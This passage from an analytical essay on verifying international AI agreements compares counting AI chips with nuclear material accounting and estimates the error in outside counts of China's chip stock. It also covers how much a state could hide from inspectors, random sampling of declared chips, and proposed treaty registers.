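The IAEA added weapons experts to the team and examined thousands more operating records. In 1993 the IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that this assessment included the HEU used in the weapons programme, and that checks on low-enriched uranium were still under way. The accounts had therefore been roughly right about the quantity of HEU but contained nothing about the bombs. An accurate count of AI chips would likewise not show what the chips had been used for.

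### A reactor as a record of its own output

Records can be false, so Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, looked for physical evidence that a state couldn't easily rewrite. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993) starts with how reactors make plutonium. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A small fraction of the neutrons also strike the permanent parts of the reactor and change some of their atoms. In many production reactors, the largest of these parts is a block of graphite. If the altered atoms decay very slowly, inspectors can use their number to calculate how many neutrons passed through the graphite over the reactor's lifetime.

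Few kinds of atom are suitable. Fetter started with the 67 radioactive types that don't occur in nature and have half-lives over 100 years. He rejected gases that might escape, fission products that could come from contamination, and others that slow neutrons don't produce, which left ten. For graphite he preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, which form from traces of calcium and nickel and have half-lives of 103,000 and 75,000 years.

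For modest exposures, the calculation is simple:

*share of calcium-40 converted ≈ σ × Φ*

In this formula, σ measures how readily calcium-40 absorbs a neutron (0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ cm²), and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. In a graphite reactor that has run for decades, Φ might be 10²², so about 0.4% of the calcium-40 would have become calcium-41. After a single production cycle, the fraction would be about a hundredth of that. This difference would test a claim like North Korea's in 1993 that it had run its reactor only at low power and never refuelled it.

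Inspectors would estimate total plutonium by taking samples at several dozen points in the core and combining the measurements with a computer model of it. Fetter expected this to be accurate to about 10%. Laboratories can measure the atoms to within a few per cent, and the rest of the error comes from uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation. The method also can't show whether neutrons made plutonium or tritium, another weapons material. This limitation mainly affects reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite.

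Fetter called for a full-scale demonstration. An American national laboratory later developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method, which uses other impurities such as boron, and tried it on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The method's developers claimed errors of a few per cent.

Even so, the graphite method is no more precise than good records. An error of 10% on the 103 tonnes of plutonium that the United States produced would be about 10 tonnes, four times the US inventory difference. But a state that had hidden a third of its output would have trouble reconciling its records with the graphite measurements.

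### Enrichment plants keep poorer records

Enrichment is harder to check because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and no permanent part shows which they made. Fetter proposed measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-234, and enrichment removes it faster than uranium-235. The higher the enrichment of the product, the less uranium-234 remains in the tails for a given amount of uranium-235. In tails from weapons-grade production, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10–12% higher than in tails from reactor-fuel production.

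A modern instrument can easily detect that difference. But the share of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10%, so using ore from two different mines could cause the same difference as making two different products. Inspectors would need samples of the ore or the product to correct for this variation. If a plant withdrew reactor fuel and HEU at the same time, the tails would have an intermediate value that several production histories could explain.

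A state might also hide the tails, but this would be difficult. Fetter calculated that concealing 10% of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. Inspectors could also date the tails from the slow build-up of decay products, so a missing year would be noticeable.

### How chips differ from uranium and plutonium

A finished AI chip is much easier to count than plutonium because each chip is a separate, numbered object. Plutonium exists as liquid, powder, metal and contamination on items such as gloves, and most of the errors described above come from weighing or sampling it in those forms. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a chip is a sealed fuel assembly, which the IAEA also tracks by number. If inspectors had a register of chips and access to the site, measurement error could not account for a missing chip.

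Chip accounting can also tolerate a larger error than plutonium accounting. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the usual objections to a ban on nuclear weapons, including that a handful of hidden weapons would give their owner an enormous advantage. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, is 0.007% of all the plutonium the United States acquired, and US accounting has never come close to that accuracy. There is no agreed significant quantity of AI chips, but if it were 100,000 H100e, it would be about 2% of the 4.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's November model estimates are in China. An accounting system as accurate as the US plutonium books would be just about sufficient, but current outside estimates of China's chips are far less accurate than that.

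| | Plutonium and HEU | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | mostly weight and composition | numbered units |
| Loss with age | 0.5 tonnes of 111.7 decayed by 2009 | perhaps 2–10% of chips a year |
| Value of old stock | almost unchanged | a 2020 A100 has about an eighth of the rated speed of a 2024 B200 |
| Source of supply | many uranium mines and nuclear facilities | a few designers, factories and memory makers |
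| Evidence at a distance | radiation, distinctive particles | heat and electricity use, like any computer |

Ageing makes chips easier to control, because a hidden stock matters less as everyone else buys faster ones, whereas plutonium from the 1960s still works. But it also makes chips harder to count, because a state could exaggerate its losses of chips more easily than its losses of uranium.

### Would a chip factory leave comparable evidence?

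Accounting for a chip factory's output is more like accounting for material at a reprocessing or enrichment plant than counting numbered goods in a warehouse, because part of what the factory makes is waste. By 2009 the United States had written off about 7% of its plutonium as waste. The share of Huawei's newer dies that is scrapped is probably closer to 65%, so a factory that misreported its yield could hide far more of its output. If it reported a yield of 30% when the true yield was 35%, it could hide one in seven good dies.

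A chip factory keeps much better records than a 1950s weapons plant did. Its software tracks each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, machines log what they process, and testers record which dies pass. Inspectors could compare these logs with chemical purchases and electricity use, as the IAEA did in South Africa. A forger would have to change all these records consistently, including the suppliers' copies.

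But most of the logs are computer files under the owner's control. Fetter pointed out that inspectors can date old paper records from their fibres and ink, while anyone with access can alter a computer file without leaving a trace. Digital signatures could prevent later changes, but only if someone signed the files while the factory was running.

No part of a chip factory keeps a lasting record of past production the way reactor graphite does. Machines wear, but technicians replace the worn parts, and chemical waste goes to treatment plants. The closest equivalent is probably a lithography machine's running total of exposures, if the machine's manufacturer keeps its own copy. On the earlier assumptions about speed and use, one machine makes 1.4 million exposures a year, enough for 35,000 wafers of 7 nm chips or 140,000 wafers of older chips that need only ten exposures each. The total doesn't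 show which chips were made, just as a reactor's neutron total doesn't show whether the neutrons made plutonium or tritium.

If inspectors could explain all but 10% of that machine's exposures, the unexplained exposures could represent 3,500 wafers of AI dies. That is enough for about 25,000 Ascend 910Cs at 14 good dies per wafer, or nearly 90,000 chips of the 950 series at 50. Some of the exposures could also be test wafers and repeated exposures. If 10% were unexplained at every machine in a large factory, the gap could hide hundreds of thousands of chips.

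Rejected dies are better physical evidence, if the factory keeps them. Inspectors could count them to check the reported yield, much as they would examine uranium tails. But there is far less scrap than there are tails, and a few trucks could remove a year's worth from a factory, so a treaty would need to require factories to store it from the start.

### Baker's comparison

Baker asks whether the whole nuclear inspection system, including the accounts, offers a model for agreements on AI, and he finds similarities. Power stations and data centres both have legitimate uses and contain secrets, and states would need to restrict companies as well as governments. In both cases, a verified account of a scarce input, uranium or advanced chips, would help.

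He concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training could become manageable if states prepared in advance by developing secure ways to inspect chips and setting up a limited system that they could later expand. He also sketches how states might declare their chips. He roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

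The historical record supports part of this optimism. Baker reviews three kinds of treaty, and in each the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure. But the record would not include failures that nobody noticed, and only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations.

The known failures also matter for a chip count. Iraq came close to making a weapon in the early 1990s by using secret facilities while inspectors checked its declared ones. The IAEA then gained wider powers, but Baker finds that it still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate undeclared sites. But Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, warns against neglecting the accounts, which remain the foundation of inspections at known plants.

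Baker acknowledges several limits to the comparison. Nuclear inspectors can find uranium particles by swiping a cloth over a surface, and he knows of no equivalent for AI. Inspectors have also never had to verify what a computer was doing. States accepted nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative.

Baker treats the concentration of the chip supply chain as an advantage over uranium, which many countries mine and process. That advantage has weakened since 2023. It still holds for Nvidia's chips, but much less for Huawei's, which increasingly combine Chinese memory with dies from SMIC. For those chips, the essential accounts are inside the state under inspection, as they were in South Africa. The IAEA could check South Africa's accounts because the government opened its plants and had kept fifteen years of records.

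## How large is the error when everything is added up?

China has not opened its chip factories or data centres to inspectors, so a count of its chips has to add up outside estimates of each source of supply. Each estimate has its own error, and the size of the combined error depends on whether these errors tend to cancel.

### A budget for the end of 2025

The table covers chips in mainland China and excludes capacity rented abroad. The figures for legal imports and smaller Chinese makers come from ChinaTalk, those for Huawei and Cambricon from Epoch AI, and the smuggling figure from Epoch AI's study of diversion and resale.

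| Source | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Huawei, 2024 and 2025 | 710,000 | 580,000–860,000 |
| Cambricon, 2024 and 2025 | 35,000 | 30,000–47,000 |
| Eight smaller Chinese makers | 160,000 | 80,000–240,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Less chips lost | −100,000 | −40,000 to −200,000 |
| **Total** | **1.93 million** | |

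Most of the uncertainty about legal imports comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of all A100s before the export controls. The upper estimate for Cambricon is based on a higher published speed for its main chip.

Some of the ranges are assumptions. ChinaTalk gives no separate range for the smaller makers, the largest of which is Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, so the table uses plus or minus 50%. The average H100e in the table is about a year old, so annual losses of 2% to 10% would have removed roughly 40,000 to 200,000 H100e.

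The total is consistent with Epoch AI's remark that smuggled chips are about a third of China's computing capacity. It also fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which says Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. Just over 5% of 20 million H100e is a little over a million, and the table's legal imports and Huawei chips add up to 1.17 million. Neither comparison is an independent check, because all these figures draw on the same sales estimates.

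An official Chinese figure, from outside this group of sources, put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. It comes from a government speech cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. It is about 50% above the 1,037 exaFLOPS that IDC had projected, according to Tao, and outsiders don't know which chips the official figure includes.

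### Why the ranges can't simply be added

The low ends of the ranges, with the highest losses, add up to 1.2 million H100e. The high ends, with the lowest losses, add up to 3.3 million. The true total would reach either extreme only if every estimate were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will probably cancel, and they combine by the same square-root rule as the plutonium measurements. Each error here is the distance from a middle estimate to one end of its range. The rule is only approximate for lopsided ranges like these, so the downward and upward errors need separate calculations (in thousands of H100e):

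*downward: √(370² + 130² + 100² + 80² + 65² + 5²) ≈ 418*

*upward: √(940² + 150² + 110² + 80² + 60² + 12²) ≈ 964*

The total is then 1.93 million, with a range of about 1.5 to 2.9 million. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from smuggling. Knowing exactly how many chips were smuggled would narrow the range to between 1.7 and 2.1 million, while knowing Huawei's exact output would still leave it at 1.5 to 2.9 million. Smuggled chips could make up 19% to 56% of the total.

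The middle estimates don't add up exactly either, because each one is a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Smuggling could be a million H100e above its median but not a million below it, and these rare high values pull up the median of any sum that includes it. Epoch AI's own results show the effect:

| Smuggled H100e | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
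| 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Simple sum of the two rows | 639,000 | 253,000–1,708,000 |
| Epoch AI's simulated total | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The simulated median is 24,000 higher than the simple sum, and the simulated interval is narrower at both ends. The 1.93 million in the budget is probably a little too low for the same reason. If smuggling follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail, its average is about 755,000 H100e, which is 95,000 more than its median.

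### Errors that move together

Errors partly cancel in a total when they are unrelated, but not when they are shared. The budget already treats Huawei's 2024 and 2025 estimates as sharing an error, because Epoch AI converts the chips to H100e with the same assumed speeds in both years. If an assumed speed is too high, it inflates both estimates. The speeds are uncertain because published ratings for the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Huawei publishes no 8-bit rating for the 910C.

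Epoch AI faced a similar problem in its smuggling model, which divides 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on the H20. Suppose the estimate for each of three equal periods could be 60% too high or too low. If the errors were unrelated, the error for the whole year would be only about 35% (60 ÷ √3). Splitting the year into twelve months, each with the same 60% error, would cut it to 17% without adding any information about smuggling. Epoch AI avoids this by adding a random factor that raises or lowers the estimates for all three periods together.

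When two errors are partly related, the formula gains a term:

*combined error = √(e₁² + e₂² + 2ρ × e₁ × e₂)*

The correlation ρ is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The budget's upward errors are 940,000 for smuggling (*e₁*) and about 212,000 for everything else (*e₂*). The top of the range is 2.9 million if ρ is 0, 3.0 million if it is 0.5 and 3.1 million if it is 1. Correlation between smuggling and the other lines matters little because smuggling accounts for most of the error. Errors shared by the two halves of the smuggling estimate matter more, since they could raise the top of the smuggling interval by 300,000.

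Some errors offset each other. The 50,000 Nvidia chips that auditors could not find at Megaspeed may be in China, or they may still be in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies could rent them. Mistaking one location for the other changes little in a count of all the chips China can use, but it makes a count of chips inside China too high or too low by about 111,000 H100e.

The ranges may also be too narrow, because they reflect the estimators' judgement. CNAS (2025) describes its smuggling estimate as a spread of possible outcomes rather than a tally of confirmed cases. Epoch AI's interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, but Bernstein's chip counts for the same year come to about 390,000. If every error in the budget were 50% larger, the total would range from 1.3 to 3.4 million.

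### ChinaTalk's totals

ChinaTalk's spring 2026 total of 2.8 million H100e (1.8 to 4.8 million) includes capacity rented abroad and breaks down as follows:

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
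| **Sum** | **2.84 million** | **1.75–4.82 million** |

The ends of the four ranges add up almost exactly to the published total range. ChinaTalk's smuggling range is also the sum of the ends for 2024 and 2025. Adding the ends amounts to assuming that every error goes in the same direction. If the four errors were unrelated, the chance of all four true values being below the bottom of their 90% ranges would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The square-root rule, which treats the errors as unrelated, gives a total range of 2.2 to 4.0 million. If the four component ranges are right, the published range is therefore probably wider than a 90% interval should be. The extra width gives some protection in case the component ranges are too narrow.

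Without rented capacity, ChinaTalk's median is 1.8 million H100e, close to the budget's 1.93 million. Domestic production is almost identical in the two estimates, because ChinaTalk also uses Epoch AI's data for Huawei. The budget includes 208,000 more smuggled H100e and subtracts 100,000 for losses, which ChinaTalk leaves out. But ChinaTalk's range for domestic production extends much lower, and using it in the budget would lower the bottom of the total's range from 1.5 to 1.4 million.

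A single news story can change these estimates. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment. Later, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gave a total of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million from the supply and demand methods.

The demand method could narrow the range if it were reliable, but its result is sensitive to the assumed share of chips in use. ChinaTalk says that changing this share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100e on average for shares between 10% and 30%. The change is about 140,000 near the central 20% and about 500,000 near 10%. If the supply and demand ranges were independent 90% intervals, combining them would cut the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom from 2.7 to about 2.1, a modest gain for the work of making a second complete estimate.

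ChinaTalk's revised model of November 2026 implies a total of about 6 million H100e, 4.8 million of them in China. These figures come from dividing the roughly 1.2 million H100e of rented capacity by its share of the total, about a fifth. If that share is rounded from anywhere between 17.5% and 22.5%, the rounding alone means the total could be between 5.3 and 6.9 million. In the model, rented clusters make up a third of the capacity that China can use to train the most advanced AI models.

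The budget can be brought forward to mid-November as a rough comparison:

*1.93 million + 0.77 million (Huawei) + 0.11 million (Cambricon) + 0.48 million (smuggled) ≈ 3.3 million H100e*

The Huawei and Cambricon figures are ten and a half months of their forecast or planned output for 2026. The smuggling figure assumes that all the suspicious server trade SemiAnalysis found was in Blackwell chips. Matching ChinaTalk's total of 4.8 million by changing only the smuggling figure would require about 2 million smuggled H100e in 2026, four times the current figure. Total smuggling since 2024 would then be about 2.6 million, which is within the 1.9 to 3.8 million implied by SemiAnalysis's claim of 1.5 gigawatts. The disagreement over China's current stock may therefore be mostly about smuggling.

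### The smallest hidden stock that would show

An outside estimator can judge whether a state has declared too few chips by setting an alarm limit, as is done for missing plutonium. If the estimator challenges any declaration below the bottom of the 90% range, an honest state has about a 5% chance of being falsely accused. With a best estimate of 1.93 million H100e, the limit is 1.51 million, or 78% of the estimate.

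If the estimate were exactly right, China could declare 1.51 million H100e and hide the other 420,000, or 22% of its stock, without setting off the alarm. The hidden chips could be 168,000 B200s or 525,000 Ascend 910Cs, slightly more computing power than the 386,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2024.

To catch a cheating state 95% of the time, the test has to work even when the estimate is unluckily low. The budget gives a 5% chance that the true stock is at least 1.5 times the best estimate. A state with 1.93 million H100e might therefore get an estimate of only 1.28 million:

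*alarm limit = 0.78 × 1.28 million ≈ 1.0 million*

*smallest stock detected 95% of the time = 1.93 − 1.0 ≈ 0.92 million H100e*

That is 48% of the whole stock, equal to 368,000 B200s. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus data centres, which made up nearly all the computing capacity Elon Musk's xAI owned at the end of 2025, have a capacity of about 550,000 H100e. A state could therefore hide more than xAI's entire capacity and still have a fair chance of avoiding an alarm. If all the errors in the budget were perfectly correlated, the state would have to hide about 64% of the stock, rather than 48%, before the test could reliably detect it.

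These figures assume the hidden chips came through channels the estimator already knows about. The estimate would not include chips from an undiscovered factory, so the test could miss an even larger stock.

### The American count

American suppliers and cloud companies publish far more data, and estimates of their holdings have much smaller percentage errors. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, stated in a filing with US regulators that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI used the chips and capacity added that year to calculate that each GPU needed 1,472 watts, then estimated CoreWeave's 2025 purchases from its quarterly power figures. The result is 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the deployed chips would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion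 CoreWeave reported.

A narrow interval may not account for a mistake in the estimate. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave had another 79,000 GPUs waiting for installation, but its totals imply only about 23,000. The 79,000 figure may be in H100e. Counting it as 79,000 Blackwell GPUs would add nearly 200,000 H100e, more than three times the width of the interval.

The American stock is so large that small percentage errors amount to huge numbers of chips. The 72% American share of 20 million H100e is about 14.4 million. Several errors are comparable to China's whole domestic output:

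- Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. It is as wide as the entire range for China's stock.
- Its model of Nvidia's sales outside China was 0.9 million H100e below the company's own figures in October 2025, while Huawei made about 0.71 million in two years.
- Its first estimate for Trainium2 was 1.1 million chips too high, or about 730,000 H100e.
- The designs that Epoch AI leaves out, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, probably hold less than 10% of the world's capacity. But 10% would be 2 million H100e, about as much as China's whole stock.

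If the Google and Nvidia errors are unrelated, they combine to about 1.1 million H100e, or 8% of the American total. The error for China's total is 22% downward and 50% upward. The American error leaves out the considerable uncertainty about where the chips are. Epoch AI can't break down the ownership of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity, and some of it belongs to cloud companies outside the United States. An American agency could build a secret stock by buying through one of the smaller owners in this group, and Nvidia's total would still include the chips.

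Planned computing clusters are also easier to track in the United States than in China. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030 because there was too little information.

### What uncounted chips do to a reduction

Missing chips matter most when an agreement makes deep cuts. If inspectors fail to count a share *u* of the stock and the state destroys a share *d* of the counted part, what remains is:

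*remaining share = (1 − d) + u × d*

Suppose inspectors miss 5% and the state destroys 90% of the rest. It keeps the uncounted 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%, which makes 14.5% of the original stock instead of 10%. A 5% counting error has left it with 45% more chips than the agreement intended. The table applies the formula to other cuts, including the shares that the outside estimate of China's stock might miss:

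| Share of counted chips destroyed | Should remain | Remains if 5% uncounted | If 22% uncounted | If 48% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 61% | 74% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 30% | 53% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 23% | 49% |

To keep the number of chips left after a cut no more than a tenth above the intended number, inspectors could miss up to 10% of the chips before a 50% cut, but only 1.1% before a 90% cut. The count can be less accurate for a freeze, because the hidden chips would stay the same fraction of the total.

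Hidden chips would also change the balance between two countries. If the United States and China each destroyed 90% of their chips and hid none, the United States would have about 1.4 million H100e and China 0.19 million, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. If China had hidden 22% of its stock and destroyed 90% of the rest, it would have 0.57 million, and the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1. An 8% undercount of the American stock would leave the United States with an extra million H100e, more than half of China's entire stock today. China would therefore need to count American chips with a smaller percentage error than the United States would need when counting China's.

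### What would narrow the range most

Better information about one line helps only as much as that line contributes to the total error. The table shows how different kinds of evidence would change the error budget for the end of 2025. The customs row assumes, for illustration, that cooperation halves the smuggling error, and the next row assumes that spot checks cut it to ±200,000 H100e.

| New information | Range for the total (million H100e) | Hidden share detected 95% of the time |
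|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51–2.89 | 48% |
| Exact legal sales from suppliers | 1.51–2.88 | 48% |
| Exact output of Chinese makers | 1.54–2.87 | 47% |
| Customs cooperation | 1.66–2.44 | 32% |
| Spot checks on buyers outside China | 1.65–2.22 | 26% |
| Exact number of smuggled chips | 1.73–2.14 | 19% |

Inspecting chips outside China would therefore help most. Suppose sellers' records showed that smaller buyers in Southeast Asia had received 2 million H100e, and inspectors looked for 500 chips picked at random from those records. If a quarter were missing, the estimate for the region would be 500,000 missing H100e, give or take 64,000. Chips usually disappear in whole shipments, so 500 chips from 50 buyers might provide only as much information as 50 independent observations, and the error would grow to about 200,000. The estimate would be an upper limit on smuggling from the region, because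 a missing chip may have been resold legally or scrapped. It would also exclude chips re-exported from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source.

In the simplified smuggling calculation, a single audit that found all of Megaspeed's missing chips would lower the total from 612,000 to 434,000 H100e, while one that confirmed they had all reached China would raise it to 790,000. Either way, the total would change by about 1.6 H100e for each missing H100e traced.

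Customs cooperation comes second because it would cover more routes than a check on selected buyers but give less conclusive results. Malaysia and China could compare their records for the $3.2 billion of servers that appear only in Chinese import figures. That would settle whether those servers were smuggled, but it would miss any goods absent from both countries' records.

Supplier records alone would barely change the range, since they would correct the figure for legal sales, which outsiders already know fairly well. Inspectors would mainly use them as a list from which to choose chips to look for. The records matter more in a count that includes rented capacity, where rentals add about as much uncertainty as smuggling. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It wants the US government to require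 cloud companies to identify their customers.

The ranking of error sources will change as China makes more of its own chips. Huawei's forecast output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, more than its total for the previous two years. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's figures for 2025 differed by about 45% in computing capacity, and an equal percentage gap in 2026 would be roughly 270,000 to 400,000 H100e. Spot checks in Southeast Asia would not reduce that gap.

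## Can chips made before an agreement be counted?

An agreement could begin tracking new AI chips at the factory, but companies have already sold millions without any common register. Those chips make up the baseline, the stock that exists when the agreement takes effect, and any error in it carries over into every later total. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, know of no central tracking of these chips apart from public estimates, which are often very uncertain.

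*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. The figures are probably in H100e, since they match Epoch AI's world total. Much of the other 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The survey treats that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell you which building they are in, and a state could order a known owner to hand some over.

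Part of the system that Baker outlines for AI chip accounts also wouldn't work for old chips. Of the at least five layers of defence he counts against secret stocks, at least two work only if a chip at an undeclared site must have come from a secret factory or a declared site, and inspectors could notice either. A chip sold in 2024 was never at a declared site, so only the methods for finding chips in storage or use would apply to it.

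### Declaring the existing stock

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public plans for existing chips. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The paper contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Within 120 days, each state would register every cluster larger than 16 H100e, giving its location, the type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days.

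Few private individuals would have to register, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit also applies to memory, which matters for chips like the H20. It takes 107 H20s to exceed the computing speed of 16 H100s, but only 14 to exceed their total memory.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Larger clusters could reach that limit sooner, so they come first in the plan for locating chips:

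| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Monitoring starts by | How easy to find, in the drafters' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | day 1 | easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | challenging |

The deadlines for all but the largest clusters roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a banned run. The plan allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate all of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach could give states more opportunity to hide chips.

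An owner might try to avoid registration by splitting up a cluster. Hiding 100,000 H100s this way would take 6,250 separate groups of 16. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to find the groups to enforce the ban.

### Matching the declaration to sales records

Sellers can supply a second list. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. National authorities would see the records in full, while foreign inspectors might check only samples.

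Suppose sellers' records show that buyers in a state received a million chips, and the state's register lists 930,000 of them. If export papers and destruction certificates account for another 30,000, the state has to explain the remaining 40,000. If someone declares chips that the sellers recorded as going to Malaysia or Thailand, the register would also reveal a smuggling route.

If every country submitted serial numbers, inspectors could compare all the registers with Nvidia's worldwide sales. A chip would be missing if its number was in no register and there was no proof it had been destroyed. Unlike the estimates of smuggling, this would identify individual missing chips, though not where they were. Every buying country would have to take part, because inspectors couldn't tell a chip in a country outside the agreement from a hidden one.

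### Gathering chips in fewer places

The draft also requires consolidation, which means keeping large clusters in buildings that inspectors can monitor. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100e would move their chips to monitored sites and use them remotely. States would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and an international technical body would have to approve it. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body certified their destruction.

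Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, but Scher and colleagues warn that moving the chips could take longer, because the receiving buildings might need to expand. Governments could speed up the move by buying chips or offering cheaper electricity to owners who moved them. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repaired them for use in an unmonitored building.

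If owners had a limited time to declare chips without penalty, they might declare some smuggled ones. Trade in export-controlled chips is already legal inside China, so a Chinese buyer's main worry would be exposing its supplier. The US government would have to promise not to prosecute suppliers on the basis of the declared serial numbers, and so give up some criminal cases. After the deadline, an owner could no longer easily excuse an undeclared cluster as an oversight.

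### What a random sample can detect

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every declared chip. They could choose serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is:

*chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The table applies this to a state that declares a million chips:

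| Declared chips that are missing | Share missing | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

Detecting the loss of a fixed number of chips takes a larger sample as the total grows, because the sample size depends on the share that is missing. Baker considers an extreme case of 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year, or 58,000 if the violation used 100,000. With 20 million chips worldwide, the same formula gives 4,600 and 460. For comparison, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year on nuclear equipment and containers.

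Sampling saves inspectors from examining every chip, but it doesn't save much travel. If the million chips were spread evenly over 100 sites, 299 random serial numbers would send inspectors to about 95 of them. If inspectors instead visited only ten sites, chosen at random, and all 10,000 missing chips came from one site that had lost everything, they would have a one-in-ten chance of visiting that site. Consolidating the chips at fewer sites would reduce the travel.

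The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they reach its place in the rack. If an operator replaced the missing chips with dummies and inspectors spotted only one in five, a sample of 299 would detect the loss of 10,000 chips 45% of the time instead of 95%. Checking the chips' secret keys would expose most dummies, but Scher and Thiergart say it's unclear whether the keys in existing chips could withstand an attack by a government.

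Operators could also claim that any missing chip had just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so inspectors can ask to see it there.

### Sites that nobody declared

In the formula, *p* is the share of *declared* chips that are missing. If a state has 1.5 million chips, declares one million and keeps every declared chip in place, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, whether inspectors check 300 chips or all one million. Sampling can catch a state that declares chips it doesn't have, perhaps to secure a larger allowance, but not one that leaves chips out of its declaration.

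To find undeclared chips, inspectors need a list of sites that the state didn't write for the agreement. They could, for example, start with the 633 large data centres that China reportedly had in 2023. If ten of them held undeclared chips, inspectors would have to visit up to 189, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. The chips might also be in a building that isn't on the list.

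Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each would need about 6 megawatts, and the world already has around 500 data centres with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and developers are getting better at training a single model across distant sites. They suggest that searching for data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100e. *How to Catch a GPU*, however, concludes that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site of even 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although building one would be difficult.

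According to Baker, the tips that led nuclear inspectors to secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran came mainly from intelligence agencies. Iraq is the only other state where he finds that the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and there the agency had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

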